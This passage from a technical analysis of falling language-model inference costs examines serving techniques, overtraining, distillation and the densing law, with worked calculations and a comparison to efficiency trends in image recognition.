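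A smaller cache saves more on longer texts. It makes little difference to a short exam question, but a long coding session can be impractical without it. Shrinking the cache can at most eliminate the cache's share of a task's cost. Providers can use the freed memory for longer texts, so they may keep benefiting from smaller caches even after the cost of a fixed task stops falling.

### Continuous batching and paged memory

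Requests differ greatly in length. If a server starts 50 together and waits for the longest to finish before starting more, most of its slots are empty towards the end. Continuous batching fills each slot with a new request as soon as the previous one finishes.

Paged memory deals with a similar waste in the cache. A server does not know in advance how long an answer will be, so a simple server reserves room for the longest possible answer. KubeDojo's *Inference Economics* explains that PagedAttention, the memory manager in the open-source serving program vLLM, reduces this waste and lets more requests run at once. PagedAttention allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows. If a server used to reserve 4,000 tokens' worth of memory for answers that average 1,000, it could fit about four times as many requests after the change. When reading parameters accounts for most of the cost, the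 cost per token would fall by nearly the same factor.

Neither technique changes what the model computes, so neither reduces quality. Both help only if there are enough customers, and neither can lower costs further once the server is full. *A Concurrency-Aware Methodology for LLM Infrastructure Cost Estimation* (2026) criticises cost estimates that assume chips are almost fully used. It compares a model serving 10 requests per second under a strict time limit with the same model serving 200 on the same chip under a looser one. The cost per token differs because the chip sits idle for different amounts of time.

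### Speculative decoding

A large model can check several tokens in one pass almost as quickly as it can produce one, as long as memory speed is the limit. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks together. The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft. This rule gives the text exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so in theory quality does not suffer.

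If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per round as

tokens per round = (1 − α^k) / (1 − α)

Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for speculative decoding with pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8 with four drafted tokens, a round yields about 2.95 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as a pass through the large model, the round takes as long as 1.4 passes, so generation is about 2.1 times as fast. Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, because even an endless draft would yield only five tokens on average at this acceptance rate.

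Erdil's cost model predicts that, at a fixed cost per token, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. Multi-token prediction is a newer version in which the large model drafts tokens with extra output layers, so it needs no second model. Patel and colleagues found that it cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens (4.4-fold) in one test, and from $2.35 to $0.11 (21-fold) in another at 150 tokens per second for each user. It had no significant effect on accuracy, which matches DeepSeek's technical report on V3.

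A 21-fold saving is far more than the number of accepted tokens can directly explain. The likely reason is that the cost per token rises steeply with the speed each user gets. A server that gets three tokens from each pass can give a user 150 tokens per second with only 50 passes per second, and slower passes allow much larger batches. The saving applies to users who need that speed, but it is a poor guide to savings on the cheapest offers, which already use large batches and which most price studies track. Patel and colleagues found smaller gains at large batch sizes, where the chip has little spare computing capacity for checking drafts. The gain is also less certain for mixture-of-experts models, because the drafted tokens may need different experts, which makes the chip read more parameters.

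### Prompt caching and separate machines for reading and writing

Prompt caching lets a server keep the keys and values from one request and reuse them for a later request that begins with the same text. It matters most for AI agents, which call a model repeatedly with a slowly growing history. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, starting with a 10,000-token prompt and adding 1,000 tokens each time. The server processes 390,000 prompt tokens in total without caching and 29,000 with it, about 13 times fewer.

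SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark, AgentX, that replays coding sessions with this kind of reuse. The fixed tests in *InferenceX v2* run without prompt caching and use random text, so they probably overstate the cost of real agent work. Exam questions share little text beyond their instructions, so prompt caching can explain little of the price decline in the earlier studies. Caching can save at most the cost of processing the repeated text, and the provider has to store the cache between calls.

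When the same chips process prompts and generate answers, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Large providers therefore use separate groups of machines for processing prompts (prefill) and generating answers (decode), and can tune each for its own bottleneck. For long prompts with short answers, a provider might use four groups for prefill and one for decode. The cache built during prefill then has to cross the network, which means sending about 500 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek R1. On Nvidia's chips, Patel and colleagues found that separation gave more tokens per chip at almost every user speed. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only with large batches and low user speeds, probably because the software was less mature. Separation leaves the output unchanged, and it offers no further gain once both groups are fully busy.

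### Software gains on unchanged chips

Tests of the same model on the same chips at different dates show how fast serving software improves as a whole. MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark with two rounds a year. NVIDIA reports these gains between September 2025 and April 2026 for the GB300 NVL72, in tokens per second per chip:

| Model and test | Gain in six months |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.77 |
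| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 1.21 |

All the requests are available at the start of the offline test, while in the server test they arrive over time and the system has to meet limits on delay. Smarter scheduling therefore has more to improve in the server test, which may be why the gains there are larger. NVIDIA credits the DeepSeek gains to faster kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic), to merging some of these kernels, and to dividing prompt processing more evenly between chips.

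Software gains were smaller in the next round, where NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports improvements of up to 1.6-fold over the April results. If the fastest-improving test got the full gain from both rounds, it would have improved 4.4-fold over the year. The dense model would have improved only about 1.5-fold if it had repeated its offline gain for a second half-year.

These are NVIDIA's figures for its own product. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that each chipmaker presents its MLPerf results to suit itself and that the results are only partly comparable. Comparing one system with itself avoids the worst of the comparability problem, but NVIDIA still chose which gains to publicise.

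SemiAnalysis's tests are more independent and show a similar pattern. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes hardware as improving in yearly jumps and software continuously. Later results suggest software improves quickly on a new chip and then slows. Between October 2025 and February 2026, output per B200 chip doubled at some speeds. Output from AMD's MI355X almost doubled in under two months. The older H200 didn't improve in four months, because its software was already close to the theoretical limit for that test.

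### Why separate gains do not multiply

An example with invented models on one H100 shows how the techniques interfere with each other. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Erdil assumes that it sustains 70% of its peak arithmetic speed and 75% of its peak memory speed, or about 700 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and 2.5 trillion bytes per second.

The dense model has 30 billion parameters at 16 bits, which take up 60 gigabytes. The sparse model has 100 billion parameters at 4 bits, which take up 50 gigabytes. For each token, it uses 10 billion parameters, made up of 4 billion that every token needs and a sixteenth of the 96 billion in its experts. Suppose the two models are equally good and each request needs 0.2 gigabytes of cache. Erdil lists no 4-bit arithmetic for the H100, so the chip expands the 4-bit numbers to 16 bits before calculating with them.

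With a single request, the dense model has to read 60.2 gigabytes per token, which takes 24.1 milliseconds. The sparse model reads only the 5 gigabytes of parameters it uses, plus the cache, and takes 2.1 milliseconds, which is 11.6 times faster. Using a quarter of the bits and a third of the parameters should give a 12-fold speedup, so the two savings multiply almost perfectly.

But no provider would run a chip this way. Filling the spare memory with caches lets the chip serve 100 requests at once with the dense model and 150 with the sparse one. With 150 requests, almost every expert has at least one token to process, so the chip reads the entire sparse model. With either model, the chip reads all 80 gigabytes in 32 milliseconds. Sparsity therefore cuts the time per token only 1.5-fold, from 0.32 milliseconds to 0.21.

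The table also includes the steps in between and a version of each model with a cache a quarter as large. The chip time per token is the longer of the reading and arithmetic times, divided by the number of requests.

| Model | Requests | Reading (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Chip time per token (ms) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 100 | 32 | 9 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Dense, 4-bit | 325 | 32 | 28 | 0.098 | 3.3 |
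| Dense, 16-bit, small cache | 400 | 32 | 34 | 0.086 | 3.7 |
| Dense, 4-bit, small cache | 1,300 | 32 | 111 | 0.086 | 3.7 |
| Sparse, 4-bit | 150 | 32 | 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Sparse, 4-bit, small cache | 600 | 32 | 17 | 0.053 | 6.0 |

Quantization alone cuts the dense model's cost by a factor of 3.3, and a smaller cache alone cuts it by a factor of 3.7. Combining them still gives a factor of 3.7, because with the small cache, arithmetic is already the bottleneck, so saving more memory has no effect. The sparse model is worse value than the dense 4-bit one until its cache is made smaller, because its extra parameters take up memory that could have held more requests. At 16 bits, the sparse model would need 200 gigabytes and would not fit on the chip.

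The cost falls sixfold, whereas multiplying the separate gains from quantization and a smaller cache by the threefold saving in arithmetic from sparsity would give a 36-fold fall.

The result also depends on how many chips the provider has. If it spreads the sparse model with the small cache over 64 H100s and the network adds no delay, each chip holds less than 3 gigabytes of parameters and has room for more than 1,500 requests. Arithmetic then becomes the limit, at 0.029 milliseconds per token. That is a third of the dense model's 0.086, and this is the only case in which the sparse model achieves its full threefold saving.

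Real systems can do worse than this arithmetic suggests. Patel and colleagues found that several optimizations worked well separately on AMD's chips but poorly together. They estimated that combining 4-bit numbers, separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers, and experts spread across many chips would beat a single server. In practice, the combination was slower when users needed fast answers, because AMD had not yet written good software for using all three together.

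### How much of the gap these techniques explain

The table below sorts the techniques by what a FLOP count would show and by whether they can keep delivering.

| Technique | Would a FLOP count show it? | Does it also cut training cost? | Where the gain ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | No | Partly, where training tolerates fewer bits | One bit per number, or earlier if quality falls |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Memory, network speed and minimum expert size |
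| Smaller attention caches | No; latent attention adds FLOP | Little | When arithmetic becomes the limit |
| Continuous batching and paged memory | No | Only when the model generates text | A full chip |
| Speculative decoding | No; it adds FLOP | Only when the model generates text | The acceptance rate and spare arithmetic |
| Prompt caching | Only if it counts operations actually run | Only when the model generates text | The share of repeated text |
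| Separate reading and writing machines | No | Only when the model generates text | Both groups fully busy |
| Faster low-level programs | No | Yes, through similar work on training software | The chip's theoretical peak |

Sparsity is the only entry that clearly lowers a standard compute estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter. In the one-chip example, total cost fell sixfold but FLOP per token fell only threefold, so a FLOP count would have left out a factor of two.

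Serving techniques now help with some training too. Most don't help in ordinary pre-training, where the developer already has all the text and can keep the chips busy. But in reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own practice answers, so anything that makes generation cheaper also makes training cheaper. Training software has also improved on its own. According to *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026), software alone increased training speed by about 20% on AMD's chips and 20% to 85% on Nvidia's. The 2.7-fold baseline for training excludes these software gains.

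Quantization, sparsity and serving software can readily explain the gap left after correcting for hardware and margins. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues' technical factor has a log rate of 1.17 a year. If better training reduces compute per token only according to the square-root rule, it accounts for about 0.50 of this. The remaining 0.67 a year adds up to a 2.9-fold saving over the 19 months of their price data. Moving from 8 to 4 bits gave a gain of roughly 1.5-fold, and six months of software work gave between 1.2- and 2.8-fold. These gains overlap and mostly come from later dates, but they make a 2.9-fold saving believable.

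Quantization, sparsity and serving software cannot fully explain Epoch AI's median trend. If prices fall 50-fold a year and the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls 2.7-fold a year, the gap between them reaches a factor of about 340 in two years, or about 170 after removing hardware gains of 1.43-fold a year. Even on the generous assumption that providers gained fourfold from quantization over those two years and 4.4-fold a year from software, and that these gains multiplied, the total would be about 78-fold. The rest would have to come from smaller models, falling margins or models tuned to the benchmarks.

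The overall MLPerf record suggests a smaller contribution than this. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reports that new hardware, software and 4-bit numbers together raised performance 5.58-fold between round 4.0 and round 6.1. MLPerf holds two rounds a year, so this took 2.5 years, a rate of about twofold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight prices fell about 4.6-fold a year, including hardware gains. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first measures performance on fixed models and the second measures dollars. But the difference suggests that more than half of the price decline, in log terms, came from changes in the models themselves.

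These savings probably cannot continue at the same pace. On one chip, the cheapest setup in the example takes 0.053 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic alone would take 0.029 milliseconds at 16 bits and 0.014 at 8 bits, so speed can improve at most 3.7-fold without a new chip or a model that needs less arithmetic. At a log rate of 0.67 a year, providers would reach that limit in about two years.

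New chips, new models and new kinds of work keep creating room for software gains. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows the cost of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on agent tasks falling 56% on Nvidia's B300 and 40% on AMD's MI355X compared with results from early October 2026. But these gains don't compound. Suppose every new chip starts at half its potential performance and software brings it to full performance within a year. Providers would record a twofold software gain on every generation, yet over many generations their costs would fall only as fast as the chips' potential performance rose. Sustained savings beyond that have to come from models that need less computing for each task because they are sparser or smaller.

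## Separating out training compute spent to make models cheaper to run

Developers can make models cheaper to run without any new ideas by spending more compute on training. The extra training can often bring a smaller model to the same quality, and a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. In the price trend, this saving looks the same as technical progress. It probably explains a substantial part of the threefold yearly fall in costs that remains after correcting for hardware and margins, but there is a limit to how much developers can save this way.

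### The square-root link

Compute-optimal training is the split between model size and data that gives the best model for a training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should then grow in roughly equal proportion. If D = kN for some constant k, the formula for training compute becomes

C = 6ND = 6kN²

so N grows with the square root of C, and so does the compute per generated token, 2N. If better methods cut the training compute needed for a capability by a factor F, the model that has it shrinks by a factor of √F. A threefold gain in training efficiency therefore cuts compute per token only about 1.7-fold. In log terms, runtime efficiency improves at half the training rate, so there is no reason to expect equal rates by default.

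*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found a similar pattern in language models published since 2012. The number of FLOP needed to process one token is usually close to the square root of the number used to train the model, though individual models vary a lot. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, the square root of which is about 5.5 × 10¹¹, and it uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

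The link assumes that better methods improve the use of parameters and the use of data equally. Suppose instead that they make each parameter a times as effective and each token of text b times as effective. In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues used, reaching a given loss with the least training compute always takes the same amounts of effective parameters and effective data. Training compute then falls by a factor of a × b, but the model shrinks only by a factor of a. If better use of data accounts for seven or eight times as much of the progress as better use of parameters, as Ho and colleagues estimated, compute per token would fall only about 1.1-fold a year.

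The link also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which aren't dense, and for reasoning models, which don't use a fixed number of tokens per answer. But it fails most often because developers expect to run a model many times and so don't train it compute-optimally.

### Overtraining

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. They kept Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and looked for the parameters and data that reach a chosen loss with the least total compute over the model's lifetime:

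total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

For example, suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects users to run 10 trillion tokens through it. A 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data minimizes total compute. Training it takes 29% more compute than training the larger model, but running it takes 55% less per token, so the total for training and use falls by 28%.

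The scaling law also gives the price of going further. If a model is s times smaller than the compute-optimal one, the data must grow by a factor of

[1 − (β/α) × (s^α − 1)]^(−1/β)

for the loss to stay the same. Training compute grows by this factor divided by s. With the exponents that Sardana and colleagues used (α = 0.336 and β = 0.283), the results are the same at every scale:

| Size relative to the compute-optimal model | Data needed | Training compute needed |
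|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1/3 | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1/4 | 12 times | 2.9 times |
| 1/5 | 26 times | 5.3 times |
| 1/8 | about 850 times | about 106 times |

Halving a model from its compute-optimal size takes little extra training compute for the same performance, because small departures from an optimum have little effect. Shrinking it further takes steeply more compute, and below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of training data is enough to match the original model's performance.

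These figures are probably optimistic. The original scaling law was fitted almost entirely to models trained on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached, but formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra data helped. They found no evidence for an earlier suggestion that models below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the larger model's loss. This doesn't show that they can, because a small model's loss could keep falling without ever reaching that level.

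Meta's Llama family shows how far one developer went. The last three columns apply the same scaling law to each model's size and data:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Saving per token in use | Training compute relative to that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (2023) | 1 trillion | 143 | 12 billion parameters | 1.7-fold | 1.1 times |
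| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 286 | 15 billion | 2.2-fold | 1.3 times |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 30 billion | 3.8-fold | 2.6 times |

Between the first and last models, released about 14 months apart, the saving from overtraining grew 2.2-fold. The calculation accounts only for the amount of data, not for improvements in the data's quality or the models' design. It also assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients fit Meta's models, which nobody outside Meta can check properly.

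Llama 3 8B is close to what a cost-minimising developer would choose. In a second version of the calculation, Sardana and colleagues minimised dollars instead of FLOP, assuming that chips use 50% of their arithmetic capacity in training but only 1% when generating text. By this calculation, the cheapest replacement for a 30-billion-parameter model that will process about 5 trillion tokens has 8.6 billion parameters and is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. Providers that fill large batches use much more than 1% of their chips' capacity, so they have less reason to shrink a model this far at the same level of demand.

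Overtraining makes runtime progress look faster, but it makes training progress look slower in some estimates. By the scaling law, Llama 3 8B used 2.6 times the training compute needed to reach its loss. In a study that uses only training compute and benchmark scores, the extra compute would count as inefficiency. Ho and colleagues' baseline is less exposed to this problem because it includes parameters and data separately.

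### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, not just the one that came next in the text.

Google's Gemma 2 family, released in 2024, includes a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a 9-billion-parameter student. Training the student alone takes about 54 billion FLOP per token. If the teacher also processes each token once, it adds another 54 billion, which doubles the training compute. The student then takes a third as much compute per token to run as the teacher.

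Training the teacher takes additional compute. A developer who needed the teacher anyway can reasonably ignore that compute, and so can a competitor who only pays for access to the teacher's outputs. But if researchers count only the compute used to train the student, gains that came from the teacher's compute look like gains from better methods.

Distillation doesn't always produce a better model for its size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared several compressed models with the models they came from on "capability density", which is roughly performance per parameter. Of the distilled Gemma 2 models and three small models pruned and distilled from Llama 3.1 8B, only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its parent. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the others had too little training after compression.

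Pruning removes the parameters that matter least. In the method that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains a model, removes a fifth of the remaining parameters, retrains it and repeats. Reaching a tenth of the original size this way takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The evidence comes from image models, and the savings may be large partly because those models were bigger than their task required.

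### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, with these techniques, a developer can cut inference compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) by using one to two orders of magnitude more training compute. They estimated that overtraining alone can usefully trade 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute (16-fold) for only about 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute (fivefold). Outside that range, saving 1% of either training or inference compute requires over 6% more of the other.

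Combining techniques helps only when they work in different ways. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, so Villalobos and Atkinson doubt that their savings can be added together. In programs that play the board game Hex, combining overtraining with a search procedure gave a range close to the sum of their separate ranges. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to reach a range of two or three orders of magnitude at most.

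Later estimates are scarce. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many output tokens reasoning models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts give 1.2.) If the better-trained models are also √10, or 3.2, times larger, each token takes 3.2 times as much compute, and the whole task would take about 4.6 times less. At that rate, reducing inference compute by one order of magnitude takes about 1.5 orders of magnitude more training compute, in the middle of the 2023 range. This is a single comparison on one benchmark, and the savings come from shorter answers instead of smaller models.

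Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate for the opposite trade, with ten times more inference often improving performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. This estimate relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not an independent check.

### How much of the price trend it could explain

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and developers use all the growth to reduce the inference compute needed for a fixed capability. If cutting inference compute by one order of magnitude requires two orders of magnitude more training compute, inference compute falls by a factor of √4.5, or 2.1, a year. If it requires only one, inference compute falls 4.5-fold a year. In natural log terms, the range is 0.75 to 1.50 a year. The technical factor on GPQA Diamond has a log rate of 1.17, which is within that range, so trading training compute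 for inference savings could in principle account for all of it without algorithmic progress.

The true share must be smaller, because developers spend much of their growing compute on more capable models, which does not lower the cost of an old capability. Overtraining also could not account for such growth for long, since growth of 4.5-fold a year would exceed its 16-fold range in less than two years.

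Developers also have a reason to stop shrinking a model well before the limit. Under the scaling law, if a model's lifetime use takes as much compute as its training, total compute is lowest when the model is about 2.6 times smaller than the compute-optimal one. If use takes three times as much compute as training, the best model is about 4.7 times smaller. Demand therefore has to grow much faster than the savings to justify shrinking the model further.

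The Llama models give a rough idea of the actual pace. A 2.2-fold saving in 14 months is a log rate of about 0.69 a year, more than half of 1.17. But Gundlach and colleagues' price data begin in April 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3 8B, so most of this saving came before the period they studied. Such progress was probably slower after that, unless developers who had trained on less data were still catching up.

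The square-root link, quantization, sparsity and serving software could together account for all of the 1.17. Adding 0.69 from overtraining would bring the total to 1.86, which is well above the central estimate but still within its wide 90% interval. At least one of these contributions was probably smaller than its rough estimate.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues' densing law states that the highest capability density among open-weight models grows exponentially. It is the best-known estimate of how fast models of a given ability shrink. They define density as

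density = effective parameters / actual parameters

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match the model's performance. The paper estimates this number by training six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitting a scaling law to their loss on benchmark answers. It then uses larger models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

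Across 29 models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or 12-fold a year. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1 in February 2023, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 11-fold a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

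This rate is far above what the training baseline and the square-root link would imply, and overtraining helps explain why. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer who trains on 15 trillion gets a higher density without any new method. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better pre-training data, citing Llama 1, trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens.

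Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law allows a rough estimate of the effect. Under that law, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 51 billion parameters to match the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion, so the extra data alone raises density about 6.3-fold. The densing law implies a rise of about 19-fold over the 14 months between Llama 1 and Llama 3, so the extra data could account for around 60% of the rise in log terms. That share is probably too high, because the scaling law overestimates the value of so much extra data. The 6.3-fold increase is larger than the 2.2-fold saving calculated above because 1 trillion tokens is too little data for a 51-billion-parameter model, which makes the reference model unusually inefficient.

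The remaining growth in density includes gains from better data, better designs and, for some models, tuning to the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues evaluated only base models, before instruction tuning, to reduce the effect of benchmark tuning. They acknowledge that many developers now mix instruction data into pre-training, so scores may still be inflated.

### Where the shrinking stops

The need to store specific facts may limit how small a model can be. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the year a particular museum opened. In earlier experiments, language models had a capacity of roughly two to four bits per parameter.

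*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether newer models store more facts than older models of the same size. Its benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 100 open-weight models, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month if the densing law applied to facts.

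Li's result comes from one preprint, and its method may favour the conclusion. Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which selects for questions where accuracy rises with size. Still, the gap between 0.13 and 1.29 is large, and the finding fits the theory. The result suggests that a small model with the same exam score as an older, larger one often has less knowledge, so the price trend at a fixed score overstates how well the cheap model replaces the expensive one.

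This floor limits how far developers can reduce a model's memory use more than how far they can reduce its compute per token. In mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token. A developer can therefore use sparsity to reduce compute per token while preserving the model's factual knowledge. A model that can search for information also needs to store less of it.

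Overtraining can make a model only so much cheaper to run, whatever the task. By the scaling law, Llama 3 8B had already achieved a 3.8-fold saving out of a possible tenfold. Halving its size again at the same loss would take more than 20 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* also describes the tradeoff as working only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it.

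The hardware-adjusted threefold figure still includes any savings that came from spending more training compute to make models cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues adjust for chip prices but not for growth in training compute, and they note that their broad definition of algorithmic progress may include better training data, distillation and mixture of experts. Tadepalli uses their figure, 1.17 log points a year, as the main estimate of runtime progress with chips held fixed, so that estimate includes any such savings too.

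With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can put more compute into training only by running fewer copies of its models or by reusing compute that better methods have freed. At the baseline rate of 2.7-fold a year, better methods would take about three years to free enough compute for that further halving of Llama 3 8B, even if the developer spent none of it on a more capable model.

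## Checking the pattern against chess engines and image recognition

Price data for language models cover only a few years, and they mix technical progress with cheaper chips, changing margins and extra training compute. Image recognition and computer chess have longer records, and researchers in both fields can count compute directly. In image recognition, the compute needed to run a model fell about as fast as the compute needed to train one, or more slowly, depending on the estimate. Chess engines had no training runs for most of their history, so nearly all their software progress came from using runtime compute more efficiently, and it was slower than in image recognition. Neither field gives much reason to expect runtime efficiency to improve faster than training efficiency.

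### Matching AlexNet with less compute

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so well on it that it set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. To do so, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs (79.1% "top-5" accuracy). They trained newer designs, mostly from public code, and recorded when each reached that level.

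The training compute is a product of three numbers:

training compute = operations per image × images in the collection × passes through the collection

AlexNet needed 90 passes over its training data. EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy after four passes, with half as many operations per image, so its training took 44 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The table splits the reduction into these two factors for each network that held the record.

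| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from fewer operations per image | Total training saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 (a rise) | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Classifying a photograph takes one run through the network, so the saving in operations per image is also the saving in inference compute. EfficientNet-b0 took 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to AlexNet's level, but only two times less to run. GoogLeNet took over four times less compute than AlexNet to train to that level, but 2.6 times as much to run.

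Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at the least inference compute needed to match AlexNet. In 2017, ShuffleNet did it with 18 times fewer operations per image, which implies a halving time of 15 months. This must have been a smaller version of ShuffleNet than the one in the table, which gave only a 5.5-fold saving.

Hernandez and Brown repeated both comparisons for ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015. EfficientNet models matched its accuracy with ten times less compute for training and ten times less for inference. The reported halving times are 17 months for training and 13 for inference, but since both savings were tenfold, that difference must come from how they dated and rounded the two comparisons.

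Two choices make the training figures less reliable than they appear. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' training steps shrank, which often improved their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Neither choice affects the 18-fold inference saving.

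### Why the two vision rates nearly coincide

Some of the new designs reduced the compute needed per image, both in training and in use. ShuffleNet replaced dense connections inside the network with sparser ones. EfficientNet scaled the network's depth, width and image resolution together, so that none was too large for the others to make use of. Hernandez and Brown cut training compute by a factor of 2.1 just by shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy.

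Other designs mainly helped networks learn faster. Batch normalization keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, and its inventors used it to reach the same accuracy with 14 times less training compute. Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, so the layer only has to learn a correction to it. Hernandez and Brown assigned credit among these designs mostly by judgement, without removing each one to measure its effect.

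If both records had belonged to the same network, training would have improved much faster than inference, because fewer passes help only training. But a developer who wants to minimise training compute can use a fairly large network and stop early, while one who wants to minimise inference compute can use a very small network and train it for longer. Language-model developers make the same trade-off when they overtrain. Each record therefore combined the shared saving in compute per image with a choice of network size and training length that favoured that record.

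The two savings are even closer when measured over the same period, with training compute down 21-fold and inference compute down 18-fold by 2017. Hernandez and Brown conclude only that the two kinds of efficiency "might improve at somewhat similar rates", and note that they have far fewer data points for inference. Two comparisons show that equal rates are possible, but are too few to show that they are normal.

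### A faster estimate for training

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the training rate from published results on ImageNet instead of retraining old networks. Their model treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped functions, one of effective compute and one of effective data, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. Effective compute (in logs) is

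C = constant + a × (year − 2012) + b × ln(compute)

The coefficient a measures how much better methods help each year, and b measures how much extra compute helps. The halving time in years is therefore ln 2 × b / a. The central estimates of 0.159 for a and 0.154 for b give about eight months. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data gives nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

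Erdil and Besiroglu explain the difference from 16 months partly by the low target that Hernandez and Brown chose. Early networks can reach an easy target with moderate extra compute, but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. In their model, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy (on the stricter test that allows only one guess) to 0.67 months at 88%. But most of the difference must come from something else in the two methods, because AlexNet scores around 63% on that test, and the model's halving time near that level is still only half of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that retraining old networks with modern software hides some of the progress, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that their version of AlexNet probably had better starting values than the original.

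| Estimate | What falls | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet level | training compute | 16 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet level | inference compute | 15 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
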